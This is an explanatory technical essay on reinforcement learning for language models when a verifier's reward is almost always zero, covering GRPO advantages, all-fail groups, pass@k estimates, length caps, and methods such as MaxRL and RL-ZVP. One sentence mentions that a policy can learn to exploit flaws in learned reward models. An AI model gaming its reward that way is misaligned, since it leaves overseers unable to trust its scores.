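# Reinforcement learning when the overseer's reward is almost always zero

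## Learning from an overseer that only says right or wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date its first large-scale use on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's judgements of its answers. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming.

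This kind of training is attractive partly because it needs no worked examples. To teach a model algebra by reinforcement, a developer needs only the final answers and a way to check attempts against them, not the written-out solutions that imitation requires. But the model has to produce the correct attempts itself, and if it almost never does, there is almost nothing to reinforce.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The base model is that model before this training began, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. The overseer is whoever or whatever assigns the reward. Yang and colleagues sort overseers by whether the judgement comes from a reward model that developers fit to recorded preferences, a fixed rule, or a language model acting as judge. A verifier is an overseer that checks responses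 automatically, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against a test suite.

Most verifiers check only the final result. They give an outcome reward, which is a single score for the whole attempt, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A process reward scores the individual steps instead. This gives more detailed feedback, but the overseer must be able to judge an unfinished argument.

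### One training step

Suppose the problem comes from a mathematics competition and its answer is 113, which the developer knows but doesn't include in the prompt. The policy writes eight rollouts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The verifier compares the last number in each rollout with 113. Two match, so two rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

Real training runs do this for many problems at once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a run of 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts per step.

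The rewards then have to become a change in the model's parameters. The oldest recipe is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a rollout, $r(x,y)$ for its reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that rollout. The average reward $J$ then rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

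The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. When rewards are 0 or 1, only correct rollouts contribute to the update.

In practice this estimate is noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline from the reward first. Subtracting a fixed number leaves the average direction unchanged, and it lets below-par attempts push their own probability down. The difference between a rollout's reward and the baseline is its advantage. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average of the group. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$,

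$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers that of every token in the other six, within limits that keep each update small. Under an outcome reward, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a false start in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the step that corrected it. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a process-reward version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

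The rewards don't have to be 0 and 1. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives −1 for a wrong answer. Replacing the six 0s above with −1 would leave the advantages unchanged, because the formula keeps only each reward's position relative to the others.

For the same reason, the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem drops out of the update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses that the verifier has graded all eight rollouts accurately, and that the standard training charts can look healthy while the updates do nothing. A group of eight successes also has advantages of 0, though less is lost. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) state in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that if the starting model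 has a high probability of earning no reward, neither GRPO nor PPO will make any progress.

### Success rate, pass@k and "hard"

Whether a group contains a success depends on the success rate, $p$, the probability that a single rollout on a given problem is correct. If rollouts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

When a problem's success rate is 1%, about 8% of groups of 8 rollouts contain at least one success, compared with 28% of groups of 32 and 72% of groups of 128. Sampling more therefore helps, but the number of rollouts needed grows as the success rate $p$ falls.

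Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they draw $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the share of possible selections of $k$ rollouts that include at least one success. The usual estimator is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) uses with $n = 32$. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and $k = 4$, then 15 of the 70 ways to choose four rollouts contain no success, so the estimate is 55/70, or about 0.79.

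*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as hard for a base model if its estimated pass@k is close to zero for a sufficiently large $k$. The definition leaves $k$ open, so any claim about hard problems needs to specify it. The paper's own hard set includes only problems that the base model failed in all 128 attempts, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

Hardness in this sense depends on both the problem and the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did not solve every time and ran them again with another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Of these, 32.3% moved between the categories of never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Even with the same model, a problem's label can change from one evaluation to the next. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used two identically configured evaluations to select problems by difficulty,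 and 88% of the problems selected by either were selected by both.

### Impossible, rare or cut off

An all-fail group can arise because a correct response has zero probability, because it has a tiny probability, or because the model reached its length limit before finishing. The rewards are identical in all three cases.

A probability of exactly zero is less common than it sounds. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the last layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so every finite response that the generation rules permit also has positive probability. Zeros come mostly from those rules. A common setting discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the model can't produce a correct response that needs one of them, however many times it is sampled.

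When every sampled response fails, the model can usually still produce correct ones, but the sample is too small to include any. A run of failures gives only an upper bound on the success rate. After $n$ failures and no successes, the standard bound, given by Wu and colleagues, puts the success rate below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence.

| Rollouts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
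|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A model that succeeds about one time in eleven can therefore still fail 32 times in a row, and no number of failures can prove that a model's success rate is exactly zero. Wu and colleagues also show that successes may appear only after thousands of attempts. On one family of generated dice puzzles, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved none of the problems within four attempts, 54% within 2,048, and all of them within 8,192.

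However, a correct answer at such large $k$ is weak evidence that the model can reason its way to it. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a more than 99.9% chance of getting the right one at least once in 8,192 tries.

The remaining cause is the cap developers put on the length of a rollout. A response that hits the cap usually has no final answer to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first training run on a simple arithmetic game in which a cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout. The reward stayed flat even though nothing was wrong with the algorithm. With the cap at 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of rollouts ran over, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

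Larger projects have the same problem in milder form. According to *Budget Internalization* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B hit the length cap on 67% of its AIME responses when the cap was 16,000 tokens, 33% at 32,000 and 7% at 64,000. When DeepSeek doubled its cap partway through training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, performance jumped at that step. *DAPO* reports that penalizing cut-off responses can penalize sound reasoning for being long, and that leaving those responses out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36.

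The cap on response length distorts the count of hard problems more when the model writes longer responses. In *MagicBeanStalk*, raising the cap from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that were hard for gpt-oss-120b from 33.1% to 10.6%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* raised a much lower cap, from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, and the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two runs at the same cap. But fewer than 10% of responses had been reaching the 1,024-token cap, so there was little distortion to correct.

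The distinction matters because cut-off responses need a different fix. Qu and colleagues find that problems that look hard only because of truncation usually cause little trouble in training, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning until it fits. *Budget Internalization* reports results consistent with this. Before training, every AIME response from Qwen3.5-4B exceeded a cap of 4,000 tokens, and after training under that cap only 22% did. Shorter reasoning does not fix a problem with a success rate of one in a million. Truncation is easy to check for, since the software that runs the model records whether each rollout stopped by itself or hit the limit.

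### How often it happens

Problems that a model never solves make up a large part of ordinary training data. *DAPO* introduced DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems that many later projects use. Qu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small but capable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on this set, with 32 attempts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens. The model made at least one correct attempt on fewer than half of the problems.

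That figure includes problems the model solves only rarely and problems it would solve if its attempts were not cut off. By the bound above, some of the "unsolved" problems may have success rates of several per cent. Other measurements are still high. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the dataset with about 14,000 problems and found no success in 32 attempts on 46.6% of them for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and on 25.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base. It is surprising that the older 1.5-billion-parameter model missed a smaller share than the newer 4-billion-parameter model in the other study. Differences in the problem set, the length limit or the answer checking could each be responsible. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the conclusion that a sizeable fraction of problems go unsolved.

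Common practice then makes the gap permanent by excluding from training the problems a model cannot yet solve. To speed up training, *DAPO* discards groups with identical rewards, which waste computation, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results.

Much stronger models face the same problem on harder questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 questions that three leading models each attempted 20 times. On 20 of the questions, all three models failed every attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 solved another 19, but each in at most 3 of its 20 attempts. These were tests rather than training runs, but similar success rates in training would leave many small groups of attempts without a single success.

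### Rare success and unreliable marking

This matters for how people might supervise AI systems on work they can barely check or can't check at all. On such work, the model may rarely succeed, and the overseer may fail to recognise correct work. These two problems often occur together and are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone.

Correct formal proofs can be rare but easy to mark. A model may need thousands of attempts to find a valid proof, but a computer can check each attempt line by line and will accept a valid one when it appears. Long-term business advice is closer to the reverse, because a model might give good advice quite often but the overseer couldn't tell which advice was good until years later. More sampling helps with proofs, but with advice it mostly produces more responses that nobody can mark. When correct work is rare, marking errors matter more. If an overseer wrongly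 accepts one in a hundred failed attempts, most of its rewards will be mistakes once fewer than about one in a hundred attempts succeed.

Rare successes are harder to find when marking is slow. Tuyls and colleagues note that in some domains an expert has to mark each attempt. If marking takes an hour, 32 attempts at one problem take up most of a working week. Successes that occur only 1% of the time are then impractical to find, although a verifier could find them in seconds.

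Most experiments on rare success use nearly error-free marking. For DAPO-MATH-17K, a language model rewrote problems so that every answer became a whole number, which a simple rule can check without error. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because a policy can learn to exploit their flaws. These choices isolate the effect of rare success well, but remedies tested this way have been shown to work only with an overseer that is almost never wrong.

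## What happens to the update when almost every attempt fails

Suppose the overseer never makes a marking error and a correct response exists, but the policy samples one only about once in ten thousand attempts. Training then slows down for two reasons. The true gradient, averaged over every response the policy could give, is very small, and the estimate from a limited number of rollouts is almost always exactly zero.

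### The gradient is proportional to the success rate

Take a single problem $x$ and let $C$ be the set of correct responses to it. The success rate $p$ is the total probability the policy gives to that set, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y \in C} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \in C\right].$$

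The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The third uses the fact that a successful response $y$ has probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p$ among successes.

The final expectation, $g^+$, is the average of the score function (the gradient of a log-probability) over successful rollouts only. When successes are rare, $g^+$ need not shrink, but the factor $p$ in front of it does. At $p = 0.0001$, the full gradient is one ten-thousandth as long as $g^+$.

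Dividing both sides by $p$ gives $\nabla \log p = g^+$, a result that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a theorem. If a problem has one correct response and the developer trains the model to imitate it, the update is also $g^+$ at full strength. The reinforcement learning update points in the same direction but is 10,000 times smaller.

### Sixteen attempts at a very hard problem

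A group of $G$ independent rollouts is an all-fail group with probability $(1-p)^G$. With a success rate of $p = 0.0001$ and $G = 16$, this is 0.9984, so about 1 group in 625 contains a success. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step. If every problem in a run of that size were this hard, about 95% of the steps would contain no success. If the success rate also never changed, the full run would produce about 530 successes from 5.3 million rollouts.

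It is also possible to count the information in each mark. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, describe the reward as a single success-or-failure bit per attempt. One bit is the maximum, and a 0/1 reward reaches it only when the two outcomes are equally likely. In general a rollout provides

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0015 at $p = 0.0001$. It takes about 680 rollouts on the harder problem to match one rollout on a problem that the model solves half the time. A success on the harder problem is worth 13.3 bits, but it almost never happens. A failure is what anyone would have predicted, and it is worth 0.00014 bits.

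### What rescaling can and can't fix

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges rare successes. If one rollout in $G$ succeeds, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the successful rollout has an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

For $G = 16$, the one success gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 0.94 before the division, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are still 0, whatever the denominator.

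*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which averages over only the successful rollouts, so a single success gets full weight no matter how many other rollouts fail. With unlimited sampling, this would follow the gradient of $\log p$ and remove the factor $p$ entirely. The table compares the average updates at $p = 0.0001$. The finite-group GRPO figure comes from a formula for groups of any size that Davis and Recht (2025) derive in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

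| Training rule | Multiplies the plain gradient by | Average update, as a share of $g^+$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 0.0001 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 3.9 | 0.0004 |
| MaxRL, groups of 16 | 15 | 0.0015 |
| GRPO, unlimited group size | 100 | 0.01 |
| Exact gradient of $\log p$ | 10,000 | 1 |

With a real group of 16 rollouts, the GRPO factor is far below the 100 in the table, which comes from the formula $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ often used in theoretical comparisons. MaxRL is just as strictly limited. *SERA* (2026) shows that with $N$ rollouts, MaxRL's average update is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$, the probability that at least one of $N-1$ rollouts succeeds. *SERA* therefore moves rollouts from easier problems to harder ones within a fixed budget. In the worked example, going from 16 rollouts to 64 would raise the factor from 0.0015 to 0.0063.

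Rescaling helps once some attempts succeed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) trained an image classifier from a low initial success rate, with a reward of 1 for the right label. The plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image, while MaxRL, given enough samples, came close to matching ordinary supervised training. On generated mazes, GRPO with 128 rollouts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. But the maze experiment began with a short supervised phase to make the initial success rate greater than zero. Davis and Recht write of cases where neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer: "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint."

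### Long flat stretches and sudden rises

The factor $p$ also affects the shape of the learning curve. Consider the simplest possible policy, with one parameter $\theta$ and success rate $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its gradient is $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. If training follows that gradient exactly, $\theta$ grows at the rate $p(1-p)$. The success rate then grows at that rate times $dp/d\theta$, which brings in the same factor again:

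$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The time to get from a starting rate $p_0$ to one half is

$$t = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

For small $p_0$ the first term dominates, so dividing $p_0$ by ten makes learning take about ten times as long. Imitation follows the gradient of $\log p$, which gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$, so its learning time grows only as $\log(1/p_0)$.

| Starting success rate | Time to reach 50% by reinforcement | Time to reach 50% by imitation |
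|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10 |

Starting from a success rate of 0.0001, the policy spends about 9,900 of its 10,017 time units below 1%. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 27 units. A chart of the whole run shows what looks like a flat line followed by a vertical jump, but the same equation applies throughout and the jump doesn't reflect a sudden discovery. GRPO's scaling with groups of 16 would shorten the wait to roughly 2,600 units and leave the shape of the curve much the same.

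Half of the wait passes while the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A developer who tested the model with 10,000 rollouts before that stretch and 10,000 after it would expect to see one success and then two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The developer therefore can't tell from a flat reward curve whether the model is improving steadily or not at all.

This analysis comes from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which studied small decision problems before anyone trained language models this way. It attributes the plateaus to the policy generating its own training data, so a policy that performs badly also learns slowly. Shared parameters make this worse, because improving at one task can push another task's success rate towards zero, where recovery is slowest. In the simulations, 20% of the runs that started from low performance passed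 through a stretch where progress per unit of time fell below 0.00001. The plateaus disappeared with supervised learning.

Long solutions are one cause of very low success rates. If a solution takes 40 steps and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds about once in 68, and at 95% about once in 8. A modest gain in per-step reliability therefore looks like a breakthrough when the verifier checks only the final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a small transformer that must chain together operations it already knows. Beyond a critical number of steps, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. The jump in the DELTA programming experiments (described in the section on partial credit) also follows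 a long stretch near zero.

The one-parameter model leaves out a lot. It uses exact gradients, whereas real training alternates between long runs of zero updates and occasional large ones. It also ignores the effect of training on other problems, which in a language model can raise $p$ long before the equation predicts, or push it toward zero. The next section discusses this second case, a collapse of coverage.

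### A run that stayed at zero

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a first serious attempt at reinforcement learning in which the average reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. Verma says only that the task was far beyond the base model's reach. The verifier gave full marks or nothing, and the model never succeeded, so every group was an all-fail group and every update was zero.

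Verma concludes that the problem was the task, not the software. The reward began to climb once training started on an easier task, with a path from there to harder ones. Before launching any run, Verma now samples some groups to check that their rewards vary and sets a rule for when to stop. A small check of this kind can rule out a hopeless run only if the success rates that matter are fairly high. At a success rate of $p = 0.0001$, there is a 78% chance that every attempt in 156 groups of 16 would fail.

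Stopping a run too early is also a risk. In another of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem had a reward of exactly 0 on about 70% of its steps. Verma drafted the order to stop it, then looked at the remaining steps and found an average reward of 0.48 and steady improvement. Together, these figures show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If the model had the same success rate on every problem, and that rate was low enough to produce so many zero-reward steps, the average reward on the other steps would have been at most 0.15. The model was learning from problems it could solve about half the time and getting nothing from the rest. Verma recommends charting the share of groups with identical rewards, counting all-fail and all-correct groups separately.

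Training only on problems with no recorded success can give mixed results, because such a set always includes some that the model failed by bad luck. Guo and colleagues used GRPO to train each of their models on the problems it had failed in all 32 attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially averaged 16.1% on four mathematics benchmarks. Training with groups of 8 attempts lowered this slightly to 14.7%, while groups of 16 raised it to 17.7%. Larger groups are more likely to include a success on problems whose true success rate is a few per cent, though they would hardly help at a rate of 0.0001.

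### Filtering out groups with identical rewards

Researchers call groups with identical rewards, whether all 0 or all 1, zero-variance groups. Deleting them changes little by itself. *DAPO*'s filtering, known as dynamic sampling, helps because it replaces them with groups with mixed rewards, which make each update less noisy. GRESO instead uses a problem's history to predict whether its group will be zero-variance and, if so, skips the problem before generating any rollouts.

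Dynamic sampling needs more rollouts when fewer groups are mixed. At $p = 0.0001$, it would go through about 625 groups to find one mixed group. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured the extra sampling in *No Prompt Left Behind*, where they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-MATH-17K with 16 rollouts per problem. The model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling a batch with mixed groups took about 50 times the usual sampling. Dynamic sampling used 1.5 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO but completed only 32 gradient steps, while GRPO completed 1,056.

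Filtering used 5.3 times as many rollouts as GRPO for the same number of steps and did no better, averaging 49.6% accuracy on six benchmarks against GRPO's 49.9%. On an easier dataset with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it used 2.5 times as many rollouts and raised the average from 31.1% to 32.9%. Filtering is therefore most useful when groups that mix successes and failures are fairly common, because it concentrates the existing training signal and the hardest problems provide almost none.

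### What failures alone can teach

Le and colleagues propose using the zero-variance groups instead. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups as they are in GRPO. In an all-correct group it raises the probability of every response, and in an all-fail group it lowers it. The size of the push varies from token to token with the entropy $H_t$, which measures how undecided the policy was at that point. In an all-fail group, the token at position $t$ gets the advantage

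$$A_t = -\alpha\left(\max_k H_k - H_t\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant (0.1 in the main experiments) and the maximum runs over all positions in the response. The token where the policy was most undecided gets no penalty, so that the policy remains free to try that branching point again. Tokens the policy was sure of get the largest penalty. The effect is milder than it sounds, because the log-probability of a near-certain token has a gradient close to zero.

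With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller one. The larger model's accuracy fell sharply under GRPO in the first 200 steps, when nearly all groups were failing, but rose steadily under RL-ZVP. These results show that the discarded groups can improve training, but not that failures alone would be enough, because both runs also had mixed groups and all-correct groups to learn from.

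There is a mathematical reason for doubt. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over all responses is zero, since probabilities must add up to 1. If $g^-$ is its average over failed rollouts, then $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$, and so

$$g^- = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, g^+.$$

Pushing away from failures moves the policy in the right direction on average, but only very weakly. Suk and Duan build their theory on the difference $g^+ - g^-$, and when successes are rare, nearly all of that difference comes from $g^+$. One variant of MaxRL subtracts the average score function over all rollouts to reduce noise, so all-fail groups contribute a small push away from their responses. At $p = 0.0001$ with groups of 16, they make up 99.84% of groups but account for only about a sixteenth of the average update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that dropping this contribution works better in practice.

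Eliminating a few wrong responses barely raises the success rate when many others remain. Suppose a problem has 10,000 equally likely responses, one of them correct. If a group of 16 different responses all fail and the update eliminates them, the success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,984. Reaching 50% would require eliminating 9,998 wrong responses, and a real problem has far more than that.

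When the responses aren't equally likely, the update from a failure can even make the correct answer less likely. Suppose the policy gives a 90% probability to one wrong answer and 5% to another, and a rollout produces the second. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, the update lowers the sampled response's parameter and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The 90% answer gains the most, and the correct answer's probability falls.

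A model learns more from failures that have something in common. If most failed attempts make the same algebra mistake, making that mistake less likely also makes many wrong responses less likely. RL-ZVP's gains may depend on this kind of generalisation, and on the entropy weighting that sets how strongly each token is penalised. Le and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the smaller model, averaging accuracy over three benchmarks.

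| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.79% |
| Adds all-fail and all-correct groups, plain −1 and +1 | 46.88% |
| Adds all-fail groups only, entropy-weighted | 47.25% |
| Adds all-correct groups only, entropy-weighted | 47.75% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90% |

Penalising every failure and rewarding every success barely helped. Even with the entropy weighting, all-fail groups on their own added less than half a point. Differences that small could easily be noise, since each figure is the best score from repeated tests during training. About 70% of the full method's gain comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

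### An earlier answer: change the starting point

Before GRPO existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a given input is small whenever the rewards of the model's responses have a small standard deviation. The theorem covers any bounded reward and also applies to PPO. The gradient therefore vanishes when all responses earn the same mediocre score, just as it does when they all earn 0. In a simplified linear model, they showed that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning, where $\sigma$ is that standard deviation, and no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training. For a 0/1 reward, $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, so these rates match the gap between 10,017 and 10 in the worked example.

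They also checked whether the problem was only a shortage of samples. In classification tasks with a handful of possible answers, they could calculate the exact gradient by looking up the reward of every answer. Even with the exact gradient, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on the inputs whose likely answers were all wrong, so more rollouts would solve only part of the problem. Supervised training on the same inputs quickly reached the maximum reward.

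On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for randomness all gave lower rewards. A larger learning rate multiplies every input's gradient by the same factor, so inputs with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. More randomness changes the gradient, but there are so many possible responses that the change is unlikely to point towards a correct one.

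A short period of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small by current standards, and the method needs at least a few correct responses from a source other than the model.

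## What has been proved about the role of the starting model

Razin and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradient by changing the starting model with a short period of supervised training. Their result does not show whether a better learning rule could have succeeded without that training. Theorists usually study this question with the combination lock, a puzzle in which only one sequence of choices earns a reward.

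### The combination lock

A lock with $N$ dials and $k$ digits on each has $k^N$ settings. Suppose that exactly one opens it, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. Every guess gets the same reply until the lock opens, so the replies can't help the learner choose its next guess, and it might as well list its guesses in advance. A list of $q$ different settings includes the right one with probability $q/k^N$, so an even chance of success takes $k^N/2$ guesses. Randomising doesn't help, since a randomised learner is only picking one such list by chance. The argument holds for any learning rule and any amount of computing power.

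With four dials of ten digits, this comes to 5,000 guesses, and with 20 dials it comes to $5 \times 10^{19}$. If the lock clicked whenever the next dial was right, the learner could set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries per dial, or 200 for all 20.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the textbook example, a chain of states with a reward only at the end. The good action moves the learner one state forward, and the bad action ends the attempt. A learner that never adapts its exploration has to guess all the actions at once, but one that can see which state it is in can find them roughly one at a time. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) points out that seeing an attempt leave the good chain immediately eliminates many candidate solutions. Modern proofs of difficulty therefore use disguised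 states, so that the learner can't tell from its observations whether it is still on the good chain. A language model is somewhere in between, because it can reread its partial solution but nothing in the text marks each line as right or wrong.

A base model makes the lock easier by making some sequences more likely than others. If it gives the right sequence probability $\alpha$, at most $1/\alpha$ sequences can be at least that probable, so a learner that tries sequences from most to least probable needs at most $1/\alpha$ guesses. A learner that samples from the model needs $1/\alpha$ guesses on average. For the lock with 20 dials, sampling from a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time takes about 1,250 guesses on average.

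### From occasional success to reliable success

After the model first finds a correct response, training still has to make it produce correct responses reliably, including on new problems. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many marks from the overseer this takes.

They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The rest of the network is frozen and turns each partial response into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi$, of length at most 1. Each problem $x$ has exactly one correct response $y^*$, made of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each. They also assume a margin $\gamma$. Some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 must score the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every alternative $y$, provided that all the earlier tokens are correct:

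$$\langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i}) \rangle \;\ge\; \langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i-1}, y) \rangle + \gamma.$$

A small $\gamma$ means that the features barely distinguish right tokens from wrong ones. The remaining quantity is $\varepsilon$, the error that the developer will accept, measured as the average probability of a wrong response on a new problem. Where the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient needs about

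$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

marks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

In this variant, the current policy attempts a problem once. If it fails, the algorithm draws more responses from an even mixture of the base model and uniformly random guessing until one succeeds or it reaches a limit of about $1/\alpha$. It then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the successful response.

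The proof relies on each problem having only one correct response. Any rewarded rollout must be $y^*$, so each non-zero update is the same step that supervised training on $y^*$ would take. For this model the supervised loss is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and standard results on gradient descent limit the total number of mistakes to about $1/\gamma^2$. After each mistake, it takes up to $1/\alpha$ further draws to find the correct response. Mistakes also become rarer as the model improves, and at an error rate of $\varepsilon$ it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ problems to reach the next one. Adding these two numbers and multiplying by the number of mistakes gives the formula.

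With $\alpha = 0.0001$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives about a million marks. An algorithm that makes only one attempt per problem needs about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon\gamma^2)$, or 100 million, because most of its attempts on the problems it still gets wrong earn no reward.

The assumption of a single correct response is unrealistic for reasoning problems, which have many valid solutions, and any particular text of several thousand tokens has a negligible probability. In practice $\alpha$ has to be the success rate, as it is in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's tests of real models, but then the convexity argument no longer applies directly.

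### The likelihood quantile

The likelihood $\alpha$ differs from problem to problem, so the error over a whole collection depends on how it is distributed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the likelihood quantile. Sort the problems by the probability that the base model $q$ gives to the correct response, and set aside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. The likelihood quantile $\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ is the probability at that point in the ranking. Formally,

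$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\left\{\alpha : \Pr_x\big[q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big] \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

Suppose a base model succeeds half the time on 60% of problems, 1% of the time on another 30%, and once in a trillion attempts on the last 10%. A developer who accepts an error of 20% can ignore the last group, so the quantile is 0.01 and each mistake requires about 100 extra draws. For an error of 5%, the quantile falls to one in a trillion. This drop can't be inferred from the average success rate, which is about 30%.

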